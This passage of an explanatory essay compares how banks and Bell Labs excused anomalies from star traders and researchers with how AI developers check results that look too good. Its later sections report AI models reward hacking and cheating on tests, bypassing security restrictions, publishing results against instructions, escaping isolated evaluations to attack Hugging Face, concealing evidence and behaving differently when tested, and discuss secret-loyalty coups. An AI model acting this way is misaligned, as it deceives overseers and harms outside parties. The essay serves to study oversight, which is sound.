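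JPMorgan cancelled or recovered more than $100 million in pay. It took about two years' pay from each of several people responsible, including Ina Drew, who had run the office, and it halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million. This is good evidence that a bank can take pay from managers over a subordinate's trading. It gives little support to the idea that the threat of losing pay makes managers act beforehand, because JPMorgan already deferred pay and could claw it back when these managers let the portfolio grow.

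### Archegos, the valued client

Managers at Credit Suisse gave similar latitude to a client, Archegos Capital Management, which managed the private fortune of the American investor Bill Hwang. Archegos used contracts called total return swaps, in which a bank pays the client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank for any fall. This let Archegos bet on shares worth far more than the money it put down. When several of those shares collapsed in March 2021, Archegos could not pay, and Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion.

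Credit Suisse had earned about $17 million from Archegos in 2020 and hoped to earn $40 million in 2021. Making up the loss would have taken more than 300 years at the 2020 rate and nearly 140 years at the rate it hoped for. The fees were low for the size of the risk, so in this case the risk rather than the profit should have looked out of proportion.

The law firm Paul, Weiss, which investigated for Credit Suisse's board, found many warnings. The bank had let Archegos put down only about 7.5% of the value of many positions. In 2020 the bank's estimate of what it could lose if Archegos failed rose to more than ten times the limit. Staff asked Archegos to accept stricter terms but let it postpone the discussion. In the weeks before the collapse, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion in gains on its swaps. Paul, Weiss concluded that staff had failed to manage the risk, but it found no fraud by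 them.

Hwang's dishonesty partly excuses Credit Suisse. Archegos misled its banks about how much it had borrowed elsewhere, and in 2024 a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison. But Credit Suisse could see its own exposure, and that this exceeded its limit, without relying on him. The bank dismissed nine people and took about $70 million from 23 people through malus and clawback. As at JPMorgan, that was less than 2% of the loss. The people who tolerated Archegos worked under some of the world's strictest pay rules, but the prospect of losing deferred pay did not make them insist on better terms.

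### Two Sigma and the copied forecasts

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that manages more than $60 billion, uses computer models to predict the prices of shares and other assets. It pays researchers partly for models that add something new. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu, one of these researchers, secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly told the firm that their forecasts were unique, although his changes had made them largely replicate those of its other models.

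A model that copies a good forecast can look valuable while only making the firm more dependent on that forecast. Suppose a firm gives ten models equal weight when deciding what to buy. If four of them are undisclosed copies of a fifth, half of the decision rests on one forecast, although the firm thinks it has ten independent forecasts. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, and cost some clients at least $165 million.

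According to the indictment announced in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), Wu changed the models after the firm had approved them and tested them on data that misrepresented how they would perform. The firm then awarded him about $23 million in year-end pay. When the firm discovered the changes, he allegedly made more to hide them. It fired him in 2024.

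Employees had noticed by March 2019 that researchers could alter models in this way, more than two and a half years before Wu allegedly began. Two Sigma did not fix the problem until August 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reported that the firm agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It had already repaid the $165 million to the affected funds and accounts (SEC, 2025). The penalties also covered a breach of the whistleblower protection rule, because Two Sigma had required some departing employees to declare that they had not complained to a government agency.

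The charges against Wu are still allegations. Prosecutors accused him in September 2025 of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and said he was a fugitive. The SEC wants a court to make him give up his gains, but that will be difficult if nobody can find him or the money, part of which prosecutors say he spent on a Manhattan apartment. If Two Sigma had deferred 60% of the $23 million, or about $13.8 million, for several years, it could have kept most of that sum. Deferral would have limited the damage without requiring anyone to ask about the models. To prevent the damage, the firm needed to lock each model after approval, or rerun it regularly and compare the results with those of the approved version.

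### How could anyone tell whether the remedies work?

Counting scandals is a poor way to judge these remedies, because scandals are rare. Suppose 30 banks each have one serious case every 20 years on average. Over five years, we would expect seven or eight cases in total. If new rules halved that number and four occurred, the rules would look successful, but there would be a 13% chance of seeing four or fewer even if they had no effect. Some frauds from those five years would also remain hidden.

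Managers' questions would be easier to measure. A bank could record every profit that exceeded a preset limit, how long the desk took to explain it, and whether any of the evidence came from outside the desk. It could then compare these records before and after a change in the pay rules. If deferral worked through fear of losing pay, managers with more unpaid bonus should ask sooner and accept fewer unsupported answers. The British changes offer a chance to test this, since the unpaid bonuses of many senior managers will shrink while those of other managers change less.

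A bank could also test its managers directly, much as many companies send their staff fake phishing emails to see who reports them. With the knowledge of a few senior people, auditors could add an invented gain to a copy of a desk's report and see whether the manager or product control asks about it. They would have to remove the gain before it reached the accounts or anyone's bonus. After enough tests, the bank could estimate how often its managers fail to ask about an unexplained profit, without waiting for a fraud.

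In nearly every public case, the bank took money from managers after a large loss, when it was obvious that they should have asked more questions. Managers would have a stronger reason to ask if banks also cut their bonuses when they could not explain a gain, before anyone knew whether the gain was real.

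## Do research laboratories give star researchers the same latitude?

A research laboratory has no daily profit for a manager to explain, but its scientists can also report results too good for the resources behind them. In 1998 Jan Hendrik Schön, a young German physicist, came to Bell Labs, the New Jersey research arm of the telecommunications equipment maker Lucent. By early 2002 physicists were exchanging rumours that he was up for a Nobel Prize. That September, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) found that he had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations examined, and Bell Labs dismissed him immediately.

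### Too much charge, too many papers

Schön said he had made transistors from carbon-based materials that usually conduct poorly. In such a transistor, a thin insulating layer separates the material from a metal gate. A voltage on the gate draws electric charge to the material's surface, and Schön's most remarkable results required an enormous amount of charge. The limit depends on how strong an electric field the layer can withstand before it breaks down:

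maximum charge per unit area = strongest field × permittivity of the layer

Permittivity measures how much charge a given field can hold in place. Schön said he used aluminium oxide, whose permittivity is about nine times that of empty space. The table applies the formula to fields and charges from Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002).

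| Case | Field, in million volts per cm | Charge, in trillion electrons per sq cm |
|---|---|---|
| Layers made by researchers trying to repeat the work | 15 | 75 |
| Average layer in Schön's unpublished draft | 23 | 110 |
| Superconductivity he reported in a plastic | 52 | 260 |
| Estimated requirement for his superconductivity results | 80 | 400 |

The other researchers' layers would have held less than a third of the charge Schön reported in the plastic. He said he made his on a coating machine at the University of Konstanz in Germany, where he had taken his doctorate. The machine was nothing special, and plenty of laboratories had far more sophisticated equipment, according to *For whom the Bell tolls?* (Farrar, 2002). His draft also described measurements spread so regularly that he would have needed about 5,000 of them to get that pattern.

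Schön's output was just as hard to explain. Goodstein (*In the matter of J Hendrik Schön*, 2002) wrote that Schön averaged a paper every eight days from 1998 to the summer of 2001, but the resulting total of about 160 papers is almost certainly too high. Natelson (*Looking back on the Schön affair*, 2018) lists about 16 for 2000, and the usual total is a little over 60 in two years, so the eight-day rate probably applies only to 2001. Natelson, who worked at Bell Labs from 1998 to 2000, thinks even the pace of late 2000 should have looked absurd. Schön had no technician, postdoctoral researcher or students, and a main step in his work supposedly took place across the Atlantic.

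### What exposed him

Research groups around the world tried to repeat Schön's results and failed, but this did not expose him. Goodstein explains that experiments in this field depend heavily on the skill and luck of whoever prepares the sample, so a failure proved little.

In April 2002, two of Schön's colleagues at Bell Labs were preparing a patent application that relied on his work when they noticed the same data in more than one place. Lydia Sohn at Princeton heard about it, and she and Paul McEuen at Cornell found more examples. Measurements contain small random variations that should differ each time, but Schön's papers showed the same variations for different materials and temperatures. In his paper on the superconducting plastic, investigators found that two supposedly separate curves matched at all but one point when they divided one of them by 3.96.

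Beasley and colleagues examined allegations about 25 papers with 20 coauthors. They upheld 16 allegations, found six troubling but not proven, and found two with no clear connection to a publication. Schön admitted replacing some data with mathematical curves, and told the committee he had felt that "a smoother curve would look much better". He insisted that he had seen the effects. The committee could not check this because he had deleted nearly all his raw data and no working device survived.

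No coauthor had witnessed any of the most important results. The committee cleared all of them of misconduct and concluded that they had mostly met their responsibilities, though it noted that science had no agreed standard for them. It left one case open, that of Bertram Batlogg, the senior physicist who had recruited Schön's crystal grower and mentored Schön. According to Times Higher Education, Batlogg told the committee that he had asked Schön probing questions and received satisfactory answers. He never went to Konstanz to watch Schön work, and he later admitted that his checks had been insufficient.

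The committee's summary contains no finding about the managers. Bell Labs had asked the committee about misconduct, the validity of the data and scientific method, and those questions did not obviously cover supervision. The committee was also not fully independent, since one of its five members worked at Bell Labs and another at a company Lucent had spun off. Beasley, who helped choose the members, said such people could help the others understand the institution, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct*.

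### Private doubts and public praise

A member of the committee recalled in *May 28, 2002* (2012) that internal records showed serious concern among the managers from at least the summer of 2001. They urged Schön to help colleagues reproduce his insulating layers and told him securing his existing results mattered more than announcing new ones.

In public, Schön's managers were much more confident. When he reported a transistor one molecule thick that autumn, Cherry Murray said in a Lucent press release that it "could lead to a new paradigm in electronics", and Federico Capasso compared its place in history to that of the first transistor. Capasso reportedly told an internal meeting that it did not matter if the work was not completely correct, because it would stimulate research that would clear things up. That remark is second-hand, but it reflects a real attitude in science that a wrong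 result can still be useful, which does not hold for an invented result.

Murray told Physics Today that management had learned of problems in autumn 2001 and put them down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. Société Générale's risk officers made much the same mistake about Jérôme Kerviel's fictitious trades. The advice to Schön was sensible if he was careless, but if he was dishonest, it still relied on his own answers. His managers could have sent someone to Konstanz to watch him make a layer, or asked him to measure one device in front of a colleague.

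The committee member could not seriously believe that any of them knew the results were false. He thought they had persuaded themselves that the problems were mistakes and that the main discoveries would survive. Natelson met the same reaction in October 2001, when he raised objections to the molecular transistor with a respected theorist at Bell Labs. He came to call it the "But he's a genius" response, in which people accepted that a particular problem might need attention but did not change their opinion of Schön. The theorist was not Schön's manager and had no obvious stake in his success, so his reaction looks more like the lenient judgement that psychologists have studied than like self-interest.

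Bell Labs also had an internal review that should have helped. Natelson's own papers went to a scientist elsewhere in the division before he could submit them to a journal. But in June 2000 Schön reported the quantum Hall effect, which appears only in extremely clean materials. Several of the world's experts on the effect worked in the same building, and they first learned of the paper when *Science* published it. John Rowell, a former director, thought the laboratory had forgotten or abandoned some of its old review procedures.

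Schön's managers had fair excuses for not supervising him more closely. Lucent's shares lost about 97% of their value between the end of 1999 and 2002, and the company was splitting off part of its business and laying people off. Schön was one of about 20 researchers in his department, at a lab that prided itself on leaving researchers alone. Natelson filled eight notebooks at Bell Labs, and nobody asked to see them. Natelson was writing from memory 16 years later, though, and both he and the committee member knew by then that Schön had fabricated data.

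### What Bell Labs gained from him

Schön brought Bell Labs prestige when its parent company was in trouble. The laboratory filed six US patent applications based on the disputed work and later withdrew them. In her book on the affair, Eugenie Samuel Reich makes a good case that the laboratory's economic situation played a part, according to CERN Courier's review, *Plastic Fantastic* (2010).

William Brinkman, vice president of research until he retired in autumn 2001, disagreed. In *Integrity in Industrial Research* (2003), he argued that Schön had done most of the work in Germany while waiting for a visa, away from corporate pressure, and that nobody planned to use his results in products. He accepted that management was "delighted" by new results from basic research. But he said most managers were paying more attention to applied work, and "we could be accused of neglect in that sense".

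His argument is a reasonable answer to the claim that Lucent pushed Schön into fraud, but it does less to explain why managers believed Schön, because anyone who is delighted and not very attentive is easier to deceive. It does point to a difference from Kidder, where Edward Cerullo's bonus depended partly on his trader's results. There is no evidence that any manager's pay at Bell Labs depended on Schön's papers. The managers did share in his reputation, but losing it does not seem to have hurt them much. Natelson writes that essentially everyone with nominal responsibility for Schön went on to a very prestigious academic post.

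### Can replication replace a cash check?

A false discovery eventually fails to work for other researchers, just as a trader's false profit eventually fails to turn into cash. Checks by other researchers have one clear advantage, since rival laboratories gain nothing from a star's success and may gain a lot from refuting him. But nobody has to do these checks, and scientists seldom publish their failures.

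Failed attempts to repeat a result can also be weaker evidence of fabrication than they seem. Suppose one spectacular result in 100 is fabricated, and a competent laboratory has a 20% chance of repeating a genuine but difficult one. If the attempts are independent, ten laboratories would all fail to repeat a genuine result about 11% of the time. Ten failures would raise the chance of fabrication from 1% to about 9%, and 20 would raise it to 47%.

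The attempts to reproduce Schön's results were not independent, because most of them needed his insulating layer, which nobody else could make. Ten failures might therefore all have had the same innocent cause. If there were an 80% chance that every laboratory would fail for that reason alone, ten failures would raise the chance of fabrication only to about 1.2%. A single supervised demonstration in Konstanz would have been much stronger evidence.

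Schön was exposed about two years after publishing his most famous papers. In the meantime, the harm fell largely on outsiders. Natelson and his first students based part of their research on Schön's claims, though he says their work proved useful anyway.

Bell Labs had no formal policy on research misconduct when the allegations arose. Afterwards, it required scientists to archive their computer records and post every manuscript internally for comment.

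### Insiders at AI developers

Outsiders could at least read Schön's papers and compare the graphs. At a company developing advanced AI, much of the research is secret, and few people elsewhere have the computing power to repeat it, so colleagues inside the company have to do most of the checking.

The stakes could eventually be much higher than a retracted paper. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this argument in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), written for a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. People who seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. Such systems could do that work instead, and the paper names three ways in which this could help a small group:

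- The leaders of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal to them alone.
- Someone could give systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

A model with a secret loyalty would behave normally in tests and everyday use, but serve one person's interests when it mattered. If governments and armies relied on it, that person would have influence over them without holding any office.

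Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and does not list star researchers. But a star researcher may have the access needed to alter a model, for himself or for someone more powerful, and his managers may have reasons not to look closely. The argument also depends on AI being far more capable than ordinary office software, and on the plotter escaping the notice of everyone else who works on the model. It is a warning about what could happen, and nobody has observed such a coup.

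### Which anomalies might a manager excuse?

Suppose a researcher uses 200,000 hours of chip time in a month, and his approved experiments account for 150,000. The other 50,000 hours are like the residual in profit attribution. They may well have gone to failed runs or to an idea he has not written up. At $2 an hour they cost $100,000, which is little compared with the value of a sought-after researcher, so a manager who thinks only about money will not question them. A better reason to question them is that nobody else knows what the chips were used for.

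Other anomalies would be just as easy to excuse.

| Anomaly | Innocent explanation | Evidence from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained use of computing power | Failed runs or early exploration | Records that match large jobs to approved projects |
| Changes that skip review | Urgent work that review would delay | A second person's approval of each change |
| Results nobody can reproduce | Unusual skill, or settings not yet written down | A colleague's rerun from the saved code and data |

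Most researchers who fit one of these descriptions would be honest, so these checks, like those on unusual profits, should be routine.

### What it costs to lose a researcher

AI researchers have had exceptional bargaining power. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large. The New York Times reported soon afterwards that Meta had agreed to pay one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Small companies are even more vulnerable to departures. In January 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that had launched publicly less than a year earlier, lost two of its co-founders to OpenAI on the same day.

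In the earlier example, a manager who had a 10% chance of driving away an honest star by asking questions needed $13 million at stake to make asking worthwhile. If rivals' offers raised that chance to 30%, he would need about $26 million. This calculation fits a research manager less well than a trading manager, because a research manager seldom receives a fixed share of what a researcher produces. But he may depend on the researcher to finish a model on time, and he would have to explain the researcher's departure to his own superiors.

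AI research has some protection that Schön's work lacked. Teams usually train large models together, and shared code and computing systems keep records of who did what. A researcher would find it harder to hide something from colleagues than a physicist working alone in another country would. How much this helps depends on whether anyone reads the records and whether the most trusted people can bypass the controls.

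The security measures that Anthropic, another leading developer, introduced in May 2025 show how hard it is to guard against insiders. They required two people to authorise access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But the company said the standard it was meeting did not cover sophisticated insiders, including people who already had access to systems that process the weights. The measures were also mainly meant to prevent theft, and a researcher could misuse or alter a model without stealing it.

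### Has an AI developer overlooked a star's anomalies?

There seems to be no public record of an AI developer noticing anomalies in a valued researcher's work and letting them pass. The comparison with Bell Labs and the banks therefore rests on incentives rather than on known cases at AI developers. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because developers have little reason to publish them and outsiders have few ways to find them.

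Some known incidents are partly similar. In May 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without authorisation, bypassing the review process for such changes. It was the second unauthorised change in about three months. The company did not say who made the May change, so it is impossible to tell whether the person's standing played a part.

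In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied files for about a year, and that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. A manager might have noticed his absence, but Ding was not known as a star, and the case did not establish that any manager had excused him.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, appears to have acted against its incentives. It dismissed an intern in August 2024, accusing him of sabotaging its model training, and later sued him for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. That December, a paper on which he was lead author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

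## Do AI developers question model results that look too good?

A valued model can pose the same problem as a valued researcher. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a test or training signal instead of doing the intended task, so the resulting score is like a false profit. In a well-known case from about ten years ago, a program learning to play a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race.

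Developers now train many models with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An undeserved high score therefore works like a bonus that nobody has to approve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent (a model that can take actions such as running code) that had to recreate a piece of software. The agent exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward.

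### Sakana's faster programs

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer. It wrote kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on Nvidia's chips. Sakana claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used software library.

The system improved 186 of the 250 operations that Sakana tried, but the median speed-up was only 1.52 times. The speed-ups of 50 times or more needed explaining, because engineers had already spent years making the standard versions fast.

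The speed of a chip's memory limits how fast a calculation can run, and anyone can check that limit. A calculation that has to move 2 gigabytes of data on a chip that can move 2,000 gigabytes a second must take at least a thousandth of a second. If the PyTorch version takes two thousandths, a replacement that does the same calculation can be at most twice as fast. A speed-up of 50 times would mean moving data 25 times as fast as the memory allows.

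Some very large speed-ups are real. For example, a program that multiplies by a matrix made up almost entirely of zeros can avoid most of the work by skipping them. So when a result is extreme, developers should check how the program achieved it.

Import AI (2025), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported that a Twitter user had examined some of Sakana AI's CUDA kernels and that some were bogus. A fault in Sakana's testing code had let programs pass without a proper check of their answers. In a correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes and promised to revise its paper. Sakana could have found the fault by asking how its best kernels exceeded the hardware's limits, but it had announced them as its main achievement. Because Sakana had published the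 kernels, an outsider with no stake in the result could test them within days.

Other researchers have since built such checks into their work. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a set of kernel-writing tasks, lists typical reward hacks, such as calling PyTorch's existing functions instead of writing a new kernel. It also offers a guide to judging whether a claimed speed-up makes sense. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model for these tasks, reports that reward hacking was common and that the model sometimes copied the reference program. The researchers added strict rules against this, and the share of correct kernels still rose from 56% to 82%.

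### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, faced a harder version of this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

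METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR then did something similar to profit attribution. It estimated the horizon three times, treating the cheating differently each time.

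| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

The way testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts (three out of six), and 70% if the tester counts cheating as success. Its horizon is therefore below, about or above 16 hours, respectively. If the test has no longer tasks, the third horizon depends on extending a curve beyond the data, which can easily produce an estimate of hundreds of hours.

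METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. Its usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gives 11.3 hours. That is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and it could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the top of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The largest figure comes from counting cheating as success, and it lies far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

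Someone who saw only the largest figure would conclude that Sol had a 50% chance of completing, on its own, a task that takes a programmer nearly seven weeks. They might give it a month-long project, or decide it was close to automating AI research. The smallest figure puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an existing Anthropic model.

METR resolved this partly by looking at other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI. These led it to believe that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, and could not fully automate AI research. But OpenAI had supplied the scores, and a comparison with the trend would also count against a model that had made a real leap.

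OpenAI advertised Sol with different results. On a broad index of intelligence, it scored within one point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 61% less time and at roughly half the estimated cost. These figures may be sound, but customers would also need to know how often the model cheats on their own work, which a high average score doesn't show.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had the right to review METR's report before it was published. METR said this had not changed its conclusions or tone, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. Even so, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and told it about misbehaviour inside the company, while Sakana's critic had only the published kernels.

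### Anthropic discards three days of training

METR could adjust its estimate for cheating, but a developer also has to keep training from rewarding it. In February 2026, while training a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and piling on disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the tasks.

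This is the clearest case of a developer questioning a good score, since the habits were earning rewards and had apparently harmed nobody. Anthropic also lost fairly little by questioning it. The loss might have been much larger if Anthropic had noticed the habits only late in training, as it did with reward hacking in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

By spring Anthropic was producing training environments (tasks and the software that runs and scores them) faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and required staff to fix each one before reinstating it. But some human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. UBS's operations staff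 had made a similar mistake when they got used to unmatched trades on Kweku Adoboli's desk.

Anthropic later tested how much such faults matter. It trained a model on 80 real environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked simulated computers outside its task, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several models Anthropic had released misbehaved as much.

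The comparison with the earlier version of the model is good evidence that rewarding false scores can make a model worse in other ways. It is weaker evidence for Anthropic's belief that its clean-up in the spring protected its released models, because Anthropic was judging its own work and no released model had the same training without the clean-up.

### A model whose results were real

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model able to work alone for very long periods had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited use inside the company then revealed behaviour that the usual tests had missed. Earlier models had stopped when they met a security restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

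The model once found a better method of training a small language model and published it on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to share the results only inside the company. The method worked, and other people used it in later record-breaking entries. Like Jérôme Kerviel's hidden gains, the result was real, so confirming it would not have revealed that the model had disobeyed its instructions.

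OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from what had gone wrong. It also began monitoring whole sessions, because a series of steps can break a rule even if each step looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed past sessions with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It judged the remaining cases to be minor and then restored limited access. Staff couldn't use the model during the pause and faced some unnecessary interruptions afterwards.

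OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and said access had resumed several weeks earlier. On the same day, OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked another company.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, with some safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages, reach the internet and break into outside systems in search of answers. An internal research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, did most of this.

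OpenAI had several earlier signs that something was wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) details the June alert, drawing on the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and others reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
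| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the message board | On-call staff decided the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed a shared software service | The security team closed known weaknesses and had the service rebuilt, and evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | Staff investigated and began stopping the evaluation |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between the last two of these signals. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

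Staff treated the July outage as a fault in one service and fixed it without finding out why supposedly isolated agents had been using that service so heavily. Société Générale's risk officers had handled Kerviel's limit breaches in much the same way. OpenAI conceded in its report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The late-May signal was easier to recognize at the time than most, because a team had already seen agents reach the internet when the rules forbade it.

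OpenAI could also have learned something from the scores. In one of the training runs for the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training rewarded this. OpenAI discovered the trend only afterwards, when it reviewed the agents' written reasoning with improved monitors. At the time, its monitoring did not cover every training run or test that involved tools.

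The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. These 198 were poor tests of honest ability, and they made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the attack. A developer could use such tasks as an alarm, since a sudden success on one would be either a real breakthrough or a sign of cheating.

But scores alone would not have revealed the full danger. Most of the agents had already got the answer by cheating. They carried on because they believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

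### What the pauses cost

After the attack, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and stopped some work in its research computing clusters. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

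OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not quantify them. It estimated that better monitoring would require additional computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. If a test needs 1,000 hours of chip time, monitoring adds about 200. The company also had legal as well as scientific reasons to investigate, because Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

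OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside tester had left the internet connected by mistake, although the models had been told they had no access to it. Anthropic had been checking only a sample of the records from most such tests, and only after the tests finished.

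Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August, pending manual review. Earlier in the year, before these incidents came to light, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. That probably cost the company more than the later pauses, though Anthropic did not say how much.

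### Astra's perfect score

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, had no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cybersecurity ability, meaning that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

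On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said it would release Astra but initially limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. The company accepted that this would hinder some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) gave the example of businesses and agencies trying to fix their own security weaknesses.

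OpenAI also reported excellent results on a test of whether a model would go after the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. It built the test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, without their production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

A developer should look closely at a perfect score like this. If a model does nothing wrong in 100 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still plausibly be as high as 3%. A model might also behave well because it recognises the test. In its June evaluation of Sol, METR had written that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Sol had sometimes reasoned about being evaluated, and OpenAI had told METR of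 attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

The two models ranked the other way round in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI measured how often each one carried out a simulated attack that nobody had asked for by slipping malicious code into software that others rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that Astra did so in 29.2% of attempts and Sol in 6.3%. Astra sometimes identified an action as out of bounds but took it anyway because it seemed harmless.

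Both results can be accurate because the tests differed. OpenAI based its test on the previous incident and had trained Astra to respect security restrictions, while AISI tested a different situation and turned off OpenAI's standard safeguards. AISI also warned that the models' awareness of being in a simulation could have affected their behaviour. Neither figure measures the risk to an ordinary user, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's zero would have had far too much confidence in the model.

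### A second pause and a cancelled release

On 20 September another OpenAI research model got past a restriction during training and contacted a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August OpenAI had said that its teams should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this was such an alert, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

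OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and several ways out, which the company said it had closed.

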